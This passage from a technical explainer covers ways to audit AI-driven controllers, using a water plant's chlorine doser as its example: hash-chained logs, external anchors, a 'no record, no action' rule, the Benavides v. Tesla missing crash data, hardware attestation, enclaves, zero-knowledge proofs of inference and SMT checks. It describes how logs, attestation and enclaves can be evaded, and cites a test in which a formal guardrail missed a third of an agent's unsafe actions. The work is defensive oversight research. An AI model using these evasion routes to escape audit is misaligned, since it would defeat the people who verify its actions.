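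The regulator and insurer must regularly exchange log heads through a channel the plant doesn't control. If the plant carries the messages, it can send each of them the head they expect to see. It is easy to agree to regular exchanges and then forget to do them.

With a public anchor, the two checkers do not need to exchange information directly, because both compare their logs with the same published value. In Agent Flight Recorder's tests, the version with anchoring detected all ten forked logs, while every version without it missed all ten. A plant could still publish two series of anchors under different identities and direct the regulator to one and the insurer to the other, so the checkers need to know in advance which identity is authoritative.

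### No record, no action

All these methods protect existing records. Unrecorded decisions require a different approach, and the strictest is a "no record, no action" rule, under which the controller releases a command only after the recorder has durably stored a record of it.

"Durably" is the important word. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while before moving it to permanent storage. If the power fails in between, the record disappears. Let *A* be the moment when the system releases a command and *S* the moment when storage is complete. A record is certain to survive a crash only if

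*S* comes before *A*

Beshane points out that a system must either wait for a record to be stored or risk a crash that leaves an action without one, and that no queue or cryptographic proof can avoid this tradeoff.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 lets its user choose, and its signed receipt states whether the record is durable. Beshane measured both options on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four threads sending requests at once:

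| Mode | Median wait | Slowest 1% took at least | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not yet durable | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data forced to storage | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, data and file details forced to storage | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

The median wait for a signed record was about 113 times longer with durable storage than without it. Records spend much of that time queuing, because the prototype stores them one at a time to keep them in order. The median was about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 32 with eight.

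The chlorine controller makes one decision at a time, so the single-thread result is the closest match. Four milliseconds is 0.4 per cent of its one-second cycle. A control loop that repeats every 10 milliseconds would lose 40 per cent of its time, and one that repeats every millisecond couldn't follow the rule. Where loops are nested, the rule can apply to the slower one alone. In a robot, that may be the loop in which an AI model chooses a new path several times a second, while simpler code adjusts the motors a thousand times a second.

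Signing adds a less predictable delay. On the Raspberry Pi, Tsai and colleagues measured a median of 0.65 milliseconds for ML-DSA-44, a smaller version of the quantum-resistant scheme described earlier, but about one signature in a hundred took more than 2.85 milliseconds. The scheme generates random-looking candidate signatures and discards those that don't meet its bounds, so some signatures need many tries. An engineer who plans for the average delay will miss deadlines, and a late command to a moving machine can itself be a failure.

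These figures are only a rough guide, because Beshane tested one simple text-matching policy, with no AI model and no network, on hardware much faster than most plant controllers. A cheap memory card may be slower, and some storage devices report that a write has succeeded before the data is safely stored. The project's history is another reason for caution. An earlier RuntimeGuard-AI paper made performance claims that its released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane acknowledges this and built the second version around claims that other people can test.

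The rule guarantees that every action has a record, but the log may still include actions that never happened. If the power fails after the recorder stores record 48213 and before the command goes out, the log contains a dose command that the pump never received. When RuntimeGuard-AI V2 restarts, it removes any half-written record from the end of the log. This is harmless in its durable modes because nobody has yet received a receipt for that record.

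The rule also does not stop the engineer's test program, which sends its command by another route. Beshane does not cover such bypasses. To block them, the pump would have to reject any command without a valid receipt for that exact dose. Checking an Ed25519 signature took 0.18 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, so the check would be fast enough. Even with this check, someone could still open a valve by hand with a spanner.

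### When a blocked recorder stops the plant

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops accepting decisions if it can't write a record, because skipping that record's number and continuing would leave a gap that looks like a deletion. This protects the evidence, but at a water plant a full memory card can stop chlorination.

The rule also lets an attacker interrupt the chlorine supply by filling the recorder's disk, without touching the controller or the pump. Before the plant adopted the rule, filling the disk could only destroy evidence. After a few such interruptions, staff may build their own bypass, and the log will then be incomplete even though they meant no harm.

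Whether the rule is worth this risk depends on what happens when a command doesn't arrive. A hospital robot that waits in a corridor because it can't record its next move is a nuisance, but a door that stays locked for the same reason may trap someone. Disinfection has to continue, so the chlorine controller should follow the rule only if the plant has a second recorder and a safe fallback dose for when recording stops. A short restart is less of a worry, since RuntimeGuard-AI V2 took just under a second to reopen, check and sort 100,000 records, which is more than a day's chlorine log.

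### "Provably complete" audit trails

Some proposals promise more than these mechanisms provide. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) aims for "tamper-evident and provably complete audit trails" for AI in areas such as trading, medicine, vehicles and energy. It is an Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It describes how existing protocols could work together and does not define a new one.

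Kamimura's case for completeness combines inclusion and consistency proofs with sequence numbers, which reveal gaps, and external anchors, which stop the operator from rebuilding the whole log. Together they work well against truncation. If the plant anchors the log's head at midnight and the employee then deletes the last hour, the shorter log can't match the anchor. They fail on the engineer's test program. Its decision never entered the log, so both heads omit it and the consistency proof succeeds. If the recorder assigns the sequence numbers, they show no gap. The anchor then commits to the incomplete log. Kamimura points out that auditors of ordinary logs can't distinguish a period without events from one whose events someone deleted. Merkle proofs resolve that doubt for records the log had already committed to, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

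A defensible claim would be that no committed record is missing. The teams with working prototypes make similar claims. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals and say that their recorder can't reveal an event suppressed within a batch. Beshane says that signed batches don't prove that no requests were omitted before signing.

Kamimura cites Certificate Transparency as a demonstration that append-only logs can address completeness. But its coverage depends heavily on browsers. The major ones reject most certificates that arrive without a log's signed promise to include them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to its owner. This is close to "no record, no action", and the recipient of the certificate enforces it, rather than the Merkle tree. A pump that rejects commands without receipts would similarly make a controller's unlogged commands ineffective.

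The draft has no official standing. It is an individual submission by a single author, Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization, who is still looking for an IETF group to take it up. It expires on 22 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It also overstates Article 12 of the EU AI Act by listing tamper-evident storage as a requirement, and it gives the original enforcement date of August 2026.

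### A missing crash record: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He looked away to retrieve a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and much of the pretrial dispute concerned one record.

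After a crash, the car's computer packs its camera images and other data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Electrek (2025), in an article that accuses Tesla of deception, reports that the upload happened within about three minutes of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. From then on, Tesla had the only easily accessible copy.

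For much of the case, Tesla said it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the complete snapshot and evidence that Tesla had received it. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) states that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along.

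Tesla called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It told the court that it had searched its indexes for the car's computer and for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the file. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, later described the company's handling of the data as "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He argued that Tesla had no reason to hide the file, because it helped the company's defence by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

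The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had acted deliberately. They alleged that someone at the company tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, that the company steered a police investigator away from asking for it, and that it later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. Their accident expert testified that Tesla had deleted data from the car after the crash (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. According to a summary of Law360's coverage, however, the manager, David Shoemaker, thought the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident but couldn't explain how.

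Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional. She granted the plaintiffs' request for sanctions only in part and ordered Tesla to pay what they had spent recovering the file.

If the car had sent the snapshot's hash and Tesla's confirmation of receipt to an independent third party in 2019, the plaintiffs could have shown from the start that the file existed and had arrived, which could have shortened the dispute by years. The only such evidence was on a chip in the wrecked car. A hash would not have restored the images, though, and it could not have shown whether Tesla lost track of the file or concealed it.

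In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and liable for $243 million in damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). It asked for a new trial and called the dispute over the data irrelevant, but Bloom upheld the verdict, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report by the site CarComplaints. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, was still pending in autumn 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that defects contributed and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

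## Proving which device and model produced an output

A complete, unaltered log can still identify the wrong model. Record 48213 gives the model hash 9f3c…e1a7, but software on the plant's equipment wrote that value. An intruder who replaces the model and also controls the recorder can keep writing the old hash. Hash chains, witnesses and anchors will then protect a false record. To rule this out, a checker needs evidence the intruder's software couldn't have produced.

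### Signed commands

If the chlorine pump accepts any well-formed command, anyone who can reach its network cable can set the dose. To prevent this, the controller signs each command with its private key, and the pump checks the signature before it acts.

As with heartbeats, the signature has to cover a time and a sequence number as well as the dose, so that nobody can resend an old command. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, describes a system that lets an AI agent take a high-risk action only after collecting signed statements from independent sources. Each statement includes an identifier for that one request and an expiry time. A chlorine command could work in a similar way:

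*σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(enc(controller, pump, sequence number, dose, expiry))*

If commands expire after two seconds, an attacker can't reuse the 13:23:33 command at 18:00. To block replays within those two seconds, the pump can reject any command whose sequence number has already been used.

A valid signature shows only that the signer had access to the key, not that the approved model computed the dose. A hardware security module, a separate device that signs with a key but never releases it, stops an intruder from copying the key. Malware on the controller can still send the module a dose of 6.10 mg/L to sign, and the module can't check whether that number came from the approved model, a different model or a technician who typed it in.

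### Three stronger claims

The table lists three claims that would tell an investigator more than a signature does, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| This device ran this software | Remote attestation | The device's attestation hardware, and that the software in its memory is what actually ran |
| This program ran on this input and gave this output | A proof of execution, or a signature from an attested enclave | The device's hardware |
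| This output follows from this committed model | A zero-knowledge proof, or a rerun of the model | The mathematics of the proof, or the checker's own computer |

The claim about the committed model is the strongest because it can hold even if an attacker has compromised every chip at the plant. But it doesn't establish where or when the calculation took place. A technician could produce the same proof on a laptop a week later, so an investigator may also want evidence about the device.

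### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a checker find out which software is in a device's memory without visiting the device. It usually takes four steps:

1. The checker sends the device a fresh random number *c*, called the challenge.
2. Trusted code on the device derives a one-time key from *c* and the device's secret key *K*, then uses it to compute a MAC over the memory contents *M*.
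3. The device returns the result.
4. The checker, who has *K* and a copy of the approved software, computes the expected result and compares the two.

In symbols, the device returns

*t = HMAC(KDF(K, c), M)*

where HMAC is a standard MAC built from a hash function and KDF is the function that derives the one-time key.

The challenge, a long random number sent with each check, prevents replay. Without it, an intruder could save the correct answer before changing the software, then send that answer at every later check. The number will practically never repeat, so a saved answer won't match a new challenge.

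Answering takes time, so an attacker could also disable a device by flooding it with requests. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes a defence in which the checker authenticates each request with the shared key. The device then rejects any challenge that isn't greater than the last one it accepted.

Attestation might have exposed Stuxnet, which had to put its own code into the controllers, but only if the malware couldn't read the key *K*. With the key, it could have computed the right answers itself. Malware can also try to move around in memory while the device computes the MAC, so that it is never in the part being read. The smallest controllers have little built-in defence against either attack.

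### VRASED: rules that a program can check

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues designed VRASED to give very small devices that defence (*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, 2018). They built it around the MSP430, a cheap 16-bit microcontroller that is used in cars and utility meters and can address only about 64 kilobytes of memory.

VRASED stores the key and the attestation code in read-only memory. A small hardware module monitors seven of the processor's signals, such as the address of the current instruction, and resets the chip as soon as anything breaks a rule. VRASED assumes that the attacker controls all the other software on the device and can use direct memory access, which lets other hardware read and write memory without going through the processor.

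In this design, only the attestation code can read the key, and it leaves no trace of the key in memory that other software can reach. A reset doesn't expose anything either. Nothing can change or interrupt the attestation code, and it computes the right answer. It also always runs from its first instruction to its last, so an attacker can't jump into the middle and use fragments of it to compute a valid answer.

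The team wrote the hardware rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. The rule that protects the key is

*G: { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R<sub>en</sub> ∧ (D<sub>addr</sub> ∈ KR) → reset }*

*G* means "at every moment". *PC* is the address of the current instruction, *CR* is the region that holds the attestation code, and *KR* is the region that holds the key. *R<sub>en</sub>* is on when the processor reads memory, and *D<sub>addr</sub>* is the address it reads. The rule requires a reset whenever code other than the attestation code tries to read the key.

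A model checker is a program that checks every state a design can reach for one that breaks a rule, whereas ordinary testing tries only some cases. The team automatically translated the hardware design into the language of a model checker called NuSMV, which confirmed in under 0.3 seconds that the design obeys all ten rules. The HMAC code came from HACL\*, a cryptographic library whose developers had already proved it correct.

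A theorem prover showed that the hardware rules and the correct HMAC code together imply that the answer reflects the memory as it was when attestation began. A cryptographic proof then showed that an attacker who could make the device attest to software it didn't contain could also forge HMACs, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The work also exposed a flaw in an earlier design called SMART, which relied on the processor turning off interrupts instantly. An attacker could have obtained the key during the brief delay before interrupts were off.

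Attesting four kilobytes of memory took 450 milliseconds on a chip running at 8 MHz. The processor can do nothing else during that time, so a plant would attest such a device occasionally rather than before every dose.

### APEX: proving that the program ran

A compromised chlorine sensor could pass attestation by keeping the approved program in memory while running a different one that outputs a false reading of 0.80 mg/L. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, extended VRASED to prevent this. They first called the system VAPE, but it appears as APEX in later papers.

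APEX adds a single bit, *EXEC*, that no software can write. The hardware sets it to 1 when the approved program starts at its first instruction. It returns the bit to 0 if the program is interrupted, if it exits early, or if anything changes its code or tampers with its output. After such a violation, only a complete new run can produce a valid proof. The device then computes

*t = HMAC(KDF(K, c), program, output, metadata)*

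where the metadata includes *EXEC* and the challenge. One of the rules in temporal logic is

*G: { (PC ∈ ER) ∧ irq → ¬EXEC }*

If an interrupt (*irq*) arrives while the processor is running code in the program's region *ER*, *EXEC* must be 0.

Malware could also let the approved program run properly, wait for a new challenge, and then request a proof without running the program again. The checker would then receive an old reading with a fresh proof. To prevent this, APEX clears *EXEC* whenever anything writes to the memory that holds the challenge.

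The security proof again uses a game. The attacker controls all the device's software and wins if the checker accepts a proof when the program didn't run to completion after the challenge, or when its output differs from the one reported. The team proved that an attacker who could win with more than negligible probability could also break VRASED.

The extra hardware is small. Look-up tables and registers are the basic building blocks of the reprogrammable chip on which the team tested the design:

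| | MSP430 alone | With VRASED | With VRASED and APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 1,904 | 1,964 | 2,206 |
| Registers | 691 | 721 | 735 |
| Reserved memory | 0 | 2,332 bytes | 2,341 bytes |
| Rules checked | – | 10 | 20 |
| Time to check them | – | 0.4 seconds | 183.6 seconds |

VRASED and APEX together add about 16 per cent more look-up tables and 6 per cent more registers to the bare chip. The paper's figures of 12 and 2 per cent are lower because they count only what APEX adds to a chip that already has VRASED. The team also considered three systems that record a program's exact path, and estimated that the one needing the least extra hardware would roughly double the number of look-up tables.

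As a demonstration, the team built a fire sensor that measured temperature and humidity and could sound a buzzer. Adapting existing code took about 30 extra lines. They describe such devices as sensors and actuators that "cannot lie", but this is true only of the software, because the device would still produce a valid proof of a misleading reading if someone held a lighter under the sensor.

APEX doesn't slow the program itself, but computing a proof over eight kilobytes takes about 900 milliseconds at 8 MHz. A controller with a one-second cycle would have only about 100 milliseconds left for everything else. APEX also bans interrupts while the program is running, when a pump controller may need to respond to an emergency stop.

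A proof of execution also doesn't show that the program is free of bugs. An attacker might exploit a bug by sending an input that makes the approved program run its own instructions in the wrong order. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX offers no protection against this by default, and builds on APEX to give the checker evidence of the path the program took.

### Attacks on the verified designs

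*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) tested how well such proofs describe real implementations. They studied VRASED and Sancus<sub>V</sub>, another small processor design with a security proof, and found many attacks that broke properties the designers had proved. Some exploited simple programming errors, and another used a previously unpublished way to extract information through direct memory access. They ran the attacks in simulations accurate to each processor cycle and demonstrated one on APEX.

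A proof applies to a mathematical model of a device, so its guarantees can fail on the real device if the hardware differs from the model, if the model leaves out something an attacker can do, or if the proof contains a mistake. The VRASED paper stated some of these assumptions. Its proof relied on an unverified compiler to translate the HMAC code correctly and on a manual conversion of that code's proved guarantees into temporal logic, and it excluded physical attacks.

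Bognar and colleagues published patches but warned that the patches don't address the underlying causes or rule out further flaws. Other systems built on VRASED may have inherited the same weaknesses, including *CASU* (2022), which uses VRASED to authenticate software updates before a device installs them. Formal verification still removes many errors that testing would miss, as the flaw in SMART shows, but a regulator should also ask who has tried to attack the finished device.

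### Proofs that allow interruptions

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) removed the ban on interrupts. Its system, PEARTS, runs on an ordinary ARM chip alongside FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system that switches between tasks on small devices to meet deadlines. PEARTS relies on TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into a secure part and an ordinary part.

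When FreeRTOS pauses the approved program, PEARTS protects the program's memory and records where the pause occurred and how long it lasted. The length can reveal an attack that delays a pump command without changing it. If another task tries to use a resource that the program needs, PEARTS allows it but records the interference in its report, so the device keeps working and the checker can reject the result.

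In tests with one task, eight sample programs ran 10.6 to 19.8 per cent more slowly. With eight competing tasks, the worst slowdown was 26.8 per cent. Setting up a proof took at most 0.08 milliseconds, and finishing it took at most 0.14 milliseconds. These times are far shorter than those for APEX, partly because the chip has built-in hashing hardware. A large AI model would take longer to hash, but one proof per second looks feasible for a small program that reads a chlorine probe or sets a pump speed.

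### Trusted execution environments for AI models

Larger AI models run on processors with far more memory, where a trusted execution environment can do a similar job. This is an isolated part of the processor, often called an enclave, whose contents even the operating system can't read or change. An AI controller could use one as follows:

1. The processor loads the program that runs the model into the enclave and hashes it.
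2. The program loads and hashes the model file, then creates a new pair of signing keys inside the enclave.
3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash, the model's hash, the new public key and the checker's challenge.
4. The checker compares both hashes with the approved values and confirms that the report came from a genuine processor.
5. From then on, the program signs each input and output with the new private key, which never leaves the enclave.

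Attestation happens only when the program starts, so each decision takes little more computation than an ordinary signature. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests using this kind of evidence for calculations such as a drug dose. The system would accept a result only with proof that it came from code whose hash an auditor had approved.

The checker has to trust the processor. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, note that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on enclave technology from Intel, AMD and ARM. They attribute these attacks to the common design, in which trusted and ordinary code share parts of the same chip so that the processor can switch between them quickly. A separate security chip avoids this sharing but is slower.

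In 2025, several academic teams published physical attacks on server enclaves. They placed inexpensive devices on the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and some teams obtained the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can produce a convincing report for software that never ran.

For a hospital that rents computing power, these attacks are a risk only if someone at the data centre carries them out. At the water plant, the operator owns the server and may have a reason to cheat. An enclave there still helps against an intruder working over the internet, but the regulator shouldn't treat it as strong evidence that the operator hasn't cheated.

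The regulator can reduce the risk by sealing and inspecting the cabinet. It should also register the identity of the specific processor whose reports it will accept. If it accepts reports from any genuine processor, the operator could extract a key from a second-hand server at home without touching the sealed one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For an AI model, the secret is usually its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the statement is

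*"I know weights W such that Commit(W) = C and f<sub>W</sub>(x) = y"*

Here *C* is a published commitment that fixes the weights without revealing them, *x* is the input, *y* is the output and *f<sub>W</sub>* is the model with those weights.

The company that owns the model first publishes *C*. Each proof must pass random challenges, and someone who could choose the weights after seeing a challenge might be able to cheat. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial language models, therefore fixes the weights when the company publishes the model, before any proof begins.

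Next, the company expresses the model as arithmetic constraints. Take a model far smaller than any real controller's, with one weight and one constant:

*dose = max(0, 3.10 − 1.25 × chlorine)*

At a reading of 0.80 mg/L, the dose is 2.10. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the company writes every value in hundredths. The multiplication becomes 125 × 80 = 10,000, and the constant becomes 31,000 so that it has the same scale as the product. This gives *s* = 31,000 − 10,000 = 21,000. Three constraints then replace the "max":

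*y ≥ 0*, *y ≥ s*, and *y(y − s) = 0*

The last constraint forces *y* to be either 0 or *s*, and the other two rule out the wrong choice. Only *y* = 21,000, which represents 2.10 mg/L, satisfies all three. To produce a valid proof for 6.10 mg/L, the company would have to change the weight or the constant, but *C* fixes both. A large language model needs billions of such multiplications.

Finally, the company runs a program that turns the satisfied constraints into a short proof, and the checker verifies the proof using *C*, *x* and *y*. Verification is much quicker than proving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. The proof took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to verify, and was 183 kilobytes long.

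A controller that had to wait for such a proof would miss 388 dosing decisions, while about 155,000 litres of water left the plant. Proving one day's decisions would take more than a year on the same equipment. The chlorine controller's network would be far smaller than Llama-2-7B, so proving its outputs would be much quicker. But a plant that used a language model could use such proofs only for later audits.

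Such a plant could prove about 222 decisions a day. If it used an unapproved model for an hour, that model would make 3,600 decisions. If the regulator chose the 222 at random after the plant had anchored its log, the chance of missing all 3,600 would be less than one in 10,000. If only one decision that day was false, the regulator would have about a 0.26 per cent chance of picking it.

*NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait for a proof by proving each layer of the network separately. The system publishes a hash of the values that pass from one layer to the next. Different machines can then prove the layers at the same time, so the total time is roughly that of running the model once and proving its slowest layer. This takes two more machines than the model has layers, so a 32-layer model needs 34 machines.

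The 2026 paper that measured zkLLM also proposes a much faster check. The company commits to all the values the model calculates while producing an output, then reveals only those along a path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, which would fit easily within the chlorine controller's one-second cycle. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes long and reveals some of the weights. The check's security also depends on the assumption that models which behave differently have noticeably different internal values, so it gives weaker assurance than a cryptographic proof.

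None of these proofs shows that the pump received the output. A dishonest operator could send the pump an output of 6.10 mg/L from one model, record 2.10 mg/L from the committed model, and supply a valid proof of the recorded value. As with signed receipts, the pump would have to check the proof before acting.

### Running the model again

A checker who has the model file can avoid most of this cryptography. The checker confirms that the file's hash is 9f3c…e1a7, runs the model on the readings in record 48213, and compares the result with the recorded dose. For a small network, an ordinary laptop could repeat a day's decisions in seconds.

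Rerunning the model can reveal an edit that the hash chain misses. If the employee rebuilt the chain before anyone else received the head, the model would still return 6.10 on the recorded readings instead of the edited value, 2.10. To hide the edit, the employee would also have to find readings that lead the model to command 2.10, which isn't difficult for someone with a copy of the model.

The main practical problem is floating-point arithmetic, the way computers usually handle fractions. Because the computer rounds after each step, the order of the steps can change the result. In standard double precision,

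*(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001*, but *0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6*

Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order on another machine, or even on another run. Because the order affects rounding, an unaltered record can fail an exact comparison.

The checker could allow a small difference. A tolerance of 0.01 mg/L would hardly matter for chlorine, but a tolerance doesn't help when a model chooses between two actions. If a car brakes whenever a score exceeds 0.5 and the score is 0.4999999, a rounding difference can turn "don't brake" into "brake". The record should therefore include the score as well as the choice.

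Making the calculation repeatable from the start is more reliable. The plant can keep the software version, processor type and order of additions the same, or use a model that calculates only with whole numbers. Whole-number sums give the same result in any order, provided that no value exceeds the available range, and such a model's calculations are also easier to prove in zero knowledge. If the model uses random numbers or carries over information from earlier readings, the record must also include the random seed or that information.

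A rerun requires the owner to let the checker use the model's weights. The chlorine controller's regulator could reasonably demand a copy, and a rerun would then be simpler and take less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. A robot manufacturer might refuse to give its model to a competitor's insurer. The manufacturer could instead have an independent laboratory do the rerun, or use zero-knowledge proofs only for the few decisions in dispute.

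## Checking recorded decisions against formal rules

A regulator can rerun the chlorine controller's model to confirm that it produces the recorded dose, but this doesn't show whether the plant's rules allowed that dose. The "rule check" field in record 48213 contains the controller's own answer. If the rule is precise enough for a program to evaluate, anyone with the rule and the values can recheck that answer without trusting the field.

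### Three rules and one record

The plant's specification has had one line so far. Suppose its engineers add two more. Writing *d<sub>i</sub>* for the dose in record *i* and *f<sub>i</sub>* for the flow, the rules are now:

1. *d<sub>i</sub> ≤ 4.00* (the dose is at most 4 mg/L)
2. *|d<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i−1</sub>| ≤ 0.20* (the dose changes by at most 0.20 mg/L a second)
3. if *f<sub>i</sub> < 50*, then *d<sub>i</sub> = 0* (no dosing below a minimum flow of 50 litres per second)

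The employee's edited version of record 48213 shows a dose of 2.10 mg/L, unchanged from record 48212, and a flow of 400 litres per second. The dose is below 4.00 mg/L and the flow is well above the minimum, so the edited record passes all three rules.

The original record 48213 failed two of the rules because its dose of 6.10 was above the maximum and 4.00 higher than the dose a second earlier. Record 48214 also failed rule 2, because the dose fell from 6.10 to 2.08. If the employee edits only record 48213, a checker who recalculates rule 2 for record 48214 finds a change of only 0.02, which passes, and the mismatch with the recorded "fail" reveals the edit. A more careful employee would change both records, so rules that compare neighbouring records make tampering harder but don't replace the hash chain.

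When every value is fixed, checking these rules takes three comparisons, which a few lines of ordinary code can do. More powerful tools become useful when some values are uncertain.

### When the values are uncertain

Suppose the true flow can differ from the meter's reading by up to 2 per cent. Another record shows a dose of 3.95 mg/L at a flow of 400, so the pump delivers 1,580 milligrams of chlorine a second. The record passes rule 1. But the true flow *F* could be anywhere from 392 to 408, and a lower flow means more chlorine in each litre. To find out whether the water could have received more than 4.00 mg/L, a checker looks for a value of *F* that satisfies

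*392 ≤ F ≤ 408* and *1580 > 4.00 × F*

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does this kind of search. The theories are areas of mathematics such as arithmetic. The solver returns "sat" and a set of values if some values satisfy all the constraints, "unsat" if none do, and "unknown" if it stops without deciding. Here it would return "sat" with a counterexample such as *F* = 392, since 1,580 divided by 392 is 4.03 mg/L, which is over the limit. For record 48213, with a dose of 2.10, the pump delivers 840 milligrams a second, which would exceed the limit only if *F* were below 210. The constraints rule that out, so the solver returns "unsat".

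The constraints describe a violation because a search for a flow at which the dose was legal could have returned *F* = 400, which would prove only that the plant might have obeyed the rule. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system in which language models draft mathematical certificates and solvers check them, also keeps uncertain quantities as unknowns when searching for a counterexample, so "unsat" means that no value in the permitted range produces one.

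An engineer could have solved this example by trying the lowest flow. With several unknowns, the worst case is harder to guess. Take the small model from the previous section, *dose = max(0, 3.10 − 1.25 × chlorine)*, and suppose that the chlorine probe can be wrong by up to 0.10 mg/L in either direction. The engineers want to know whether probe errors alone could make the model break rule 2. The unknowns are the true chlorine level, which stays the same, and the probe's errors in two successive seconds. A solver could return this counterexample:

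| | First second | Next second |
|---|---|---|
| True chlorine | 0.80 mg/L | 0.80 mg/L |
| Probe error | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Reading | 0.90 mg/L | 0.70 mg/L |
| Dose | 1.975 mg/L | 2.225 mg/L |

The dose rises by 0.25 mg/L although the water hasn't changed. If the probe's error is at most 0.08, the largest possible change in dose is exactly 0.20 and the solver returns "unsat". This proves that probe error alone can't break the rule at any chlorine level, which engineers couldn't have established with any number of test readings.

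A solver can also find faults in the rules. The engineers can have it search for a legal previous dose and a flow for which no new dose satisfies all three rules. For example, if the previous dose was 2.10 and the flow drops to 40, rule 3 requires a dose of zero and rule 2 requires at least 1.90. Whatever the controller does, its record will show a failure. Exempting low-flow shutdowns from rule 2 removes the conflict.

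### Formal Decision Traces

*Formal Decision Traces for Data-Driven Verification and Post-Quantum Attestation* proposes attaching formal checks to the outputs of AI systems in hospitals, infrastructure and vehicles. A Formal Decision Trace is a structured record that includes a machine-checkable proof certificate. The design combines neural language models with an SMT solver, and is meant to replace explanations that estimate which inputs influenced a model, because these describe the model's behaviour without guaranteeing that the output obeys any constraint.

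A useful trace for the chlorine controller would contain the readings, the dose, the three rules in the solver's language, the verdict and the evidence for it.

The proof of concept uses Z3, a widely used SMT solver, on examples from healthcare, industrial control and autonomous vehicles. Each query took 2 to 4 milliseconds over 100 trials. At that speed, a regulator could recheck a day of chlorine records in under six minutes. But a delay as rare as one query in 10,000 would probably not appear in 100 trials, and the chlorine controller would make 10,000 decisions in less than three hours.

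Another test increased the number of constraints to 500, and the solver still took less than 2 milliseconds. This was no slower than the ordinary queries, so the extra constraints were probably simple, or the two timings covered different steps. Solver time depends on how constraints interact as well as how many there are, so 500 limits on separate readings can be easier to solve than ten equations that multiply unknowns together.

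The design also has a second checking channel, which agreed with the first in all 21 of the preprint's test cases. This agreement is reassuring only if the channels can fail in different ways. At the water plant, ordinary code could evaluate the rules while Z3 checks the formal version, and a disagreement would then reveal a mistake in one of them. If both used the same faulty translation of a rule, they would agree on the wrong answer. Even if the 21 cases were a random sample, perfect agreement would be compatible with disagreement in up to about 13 per cent of all cases.

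The preprint reports that its tests detected tampering in every component of a trace. It only proposes the ML-DSA signature. The reported times are for verification queries, so a plant would have to add the time for signing.

### "Any encodable violation"

*Formal Decision Traces* claims that checking constraints detects "any encodable violation", which probabilistic guardrails can't guarantee. A guardrail is a filter that blocks an AI system's unsafe outputs, and many guardrails are AI models themselves. The claim is correct if the rules express what the engineers meant, the recorded values are true, and the solver finishes with a correct result.

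However, formal rules can miss a violation they could have covered if nobody has written a rule for it. The water plant's three rules, for example, still set no minimum dose. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) measured the effect of such gaps on an AI agent working in a test file system. Koomullil's system allowed an action only if it satisfied formal conditions. It blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions introduced in the experiment, below the target of 95 per cent, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent. It didn't block any harmless deletions or similar actions. The developer could use the log of missed actions to identify and add the missing clauses, but only after those actions had got through.

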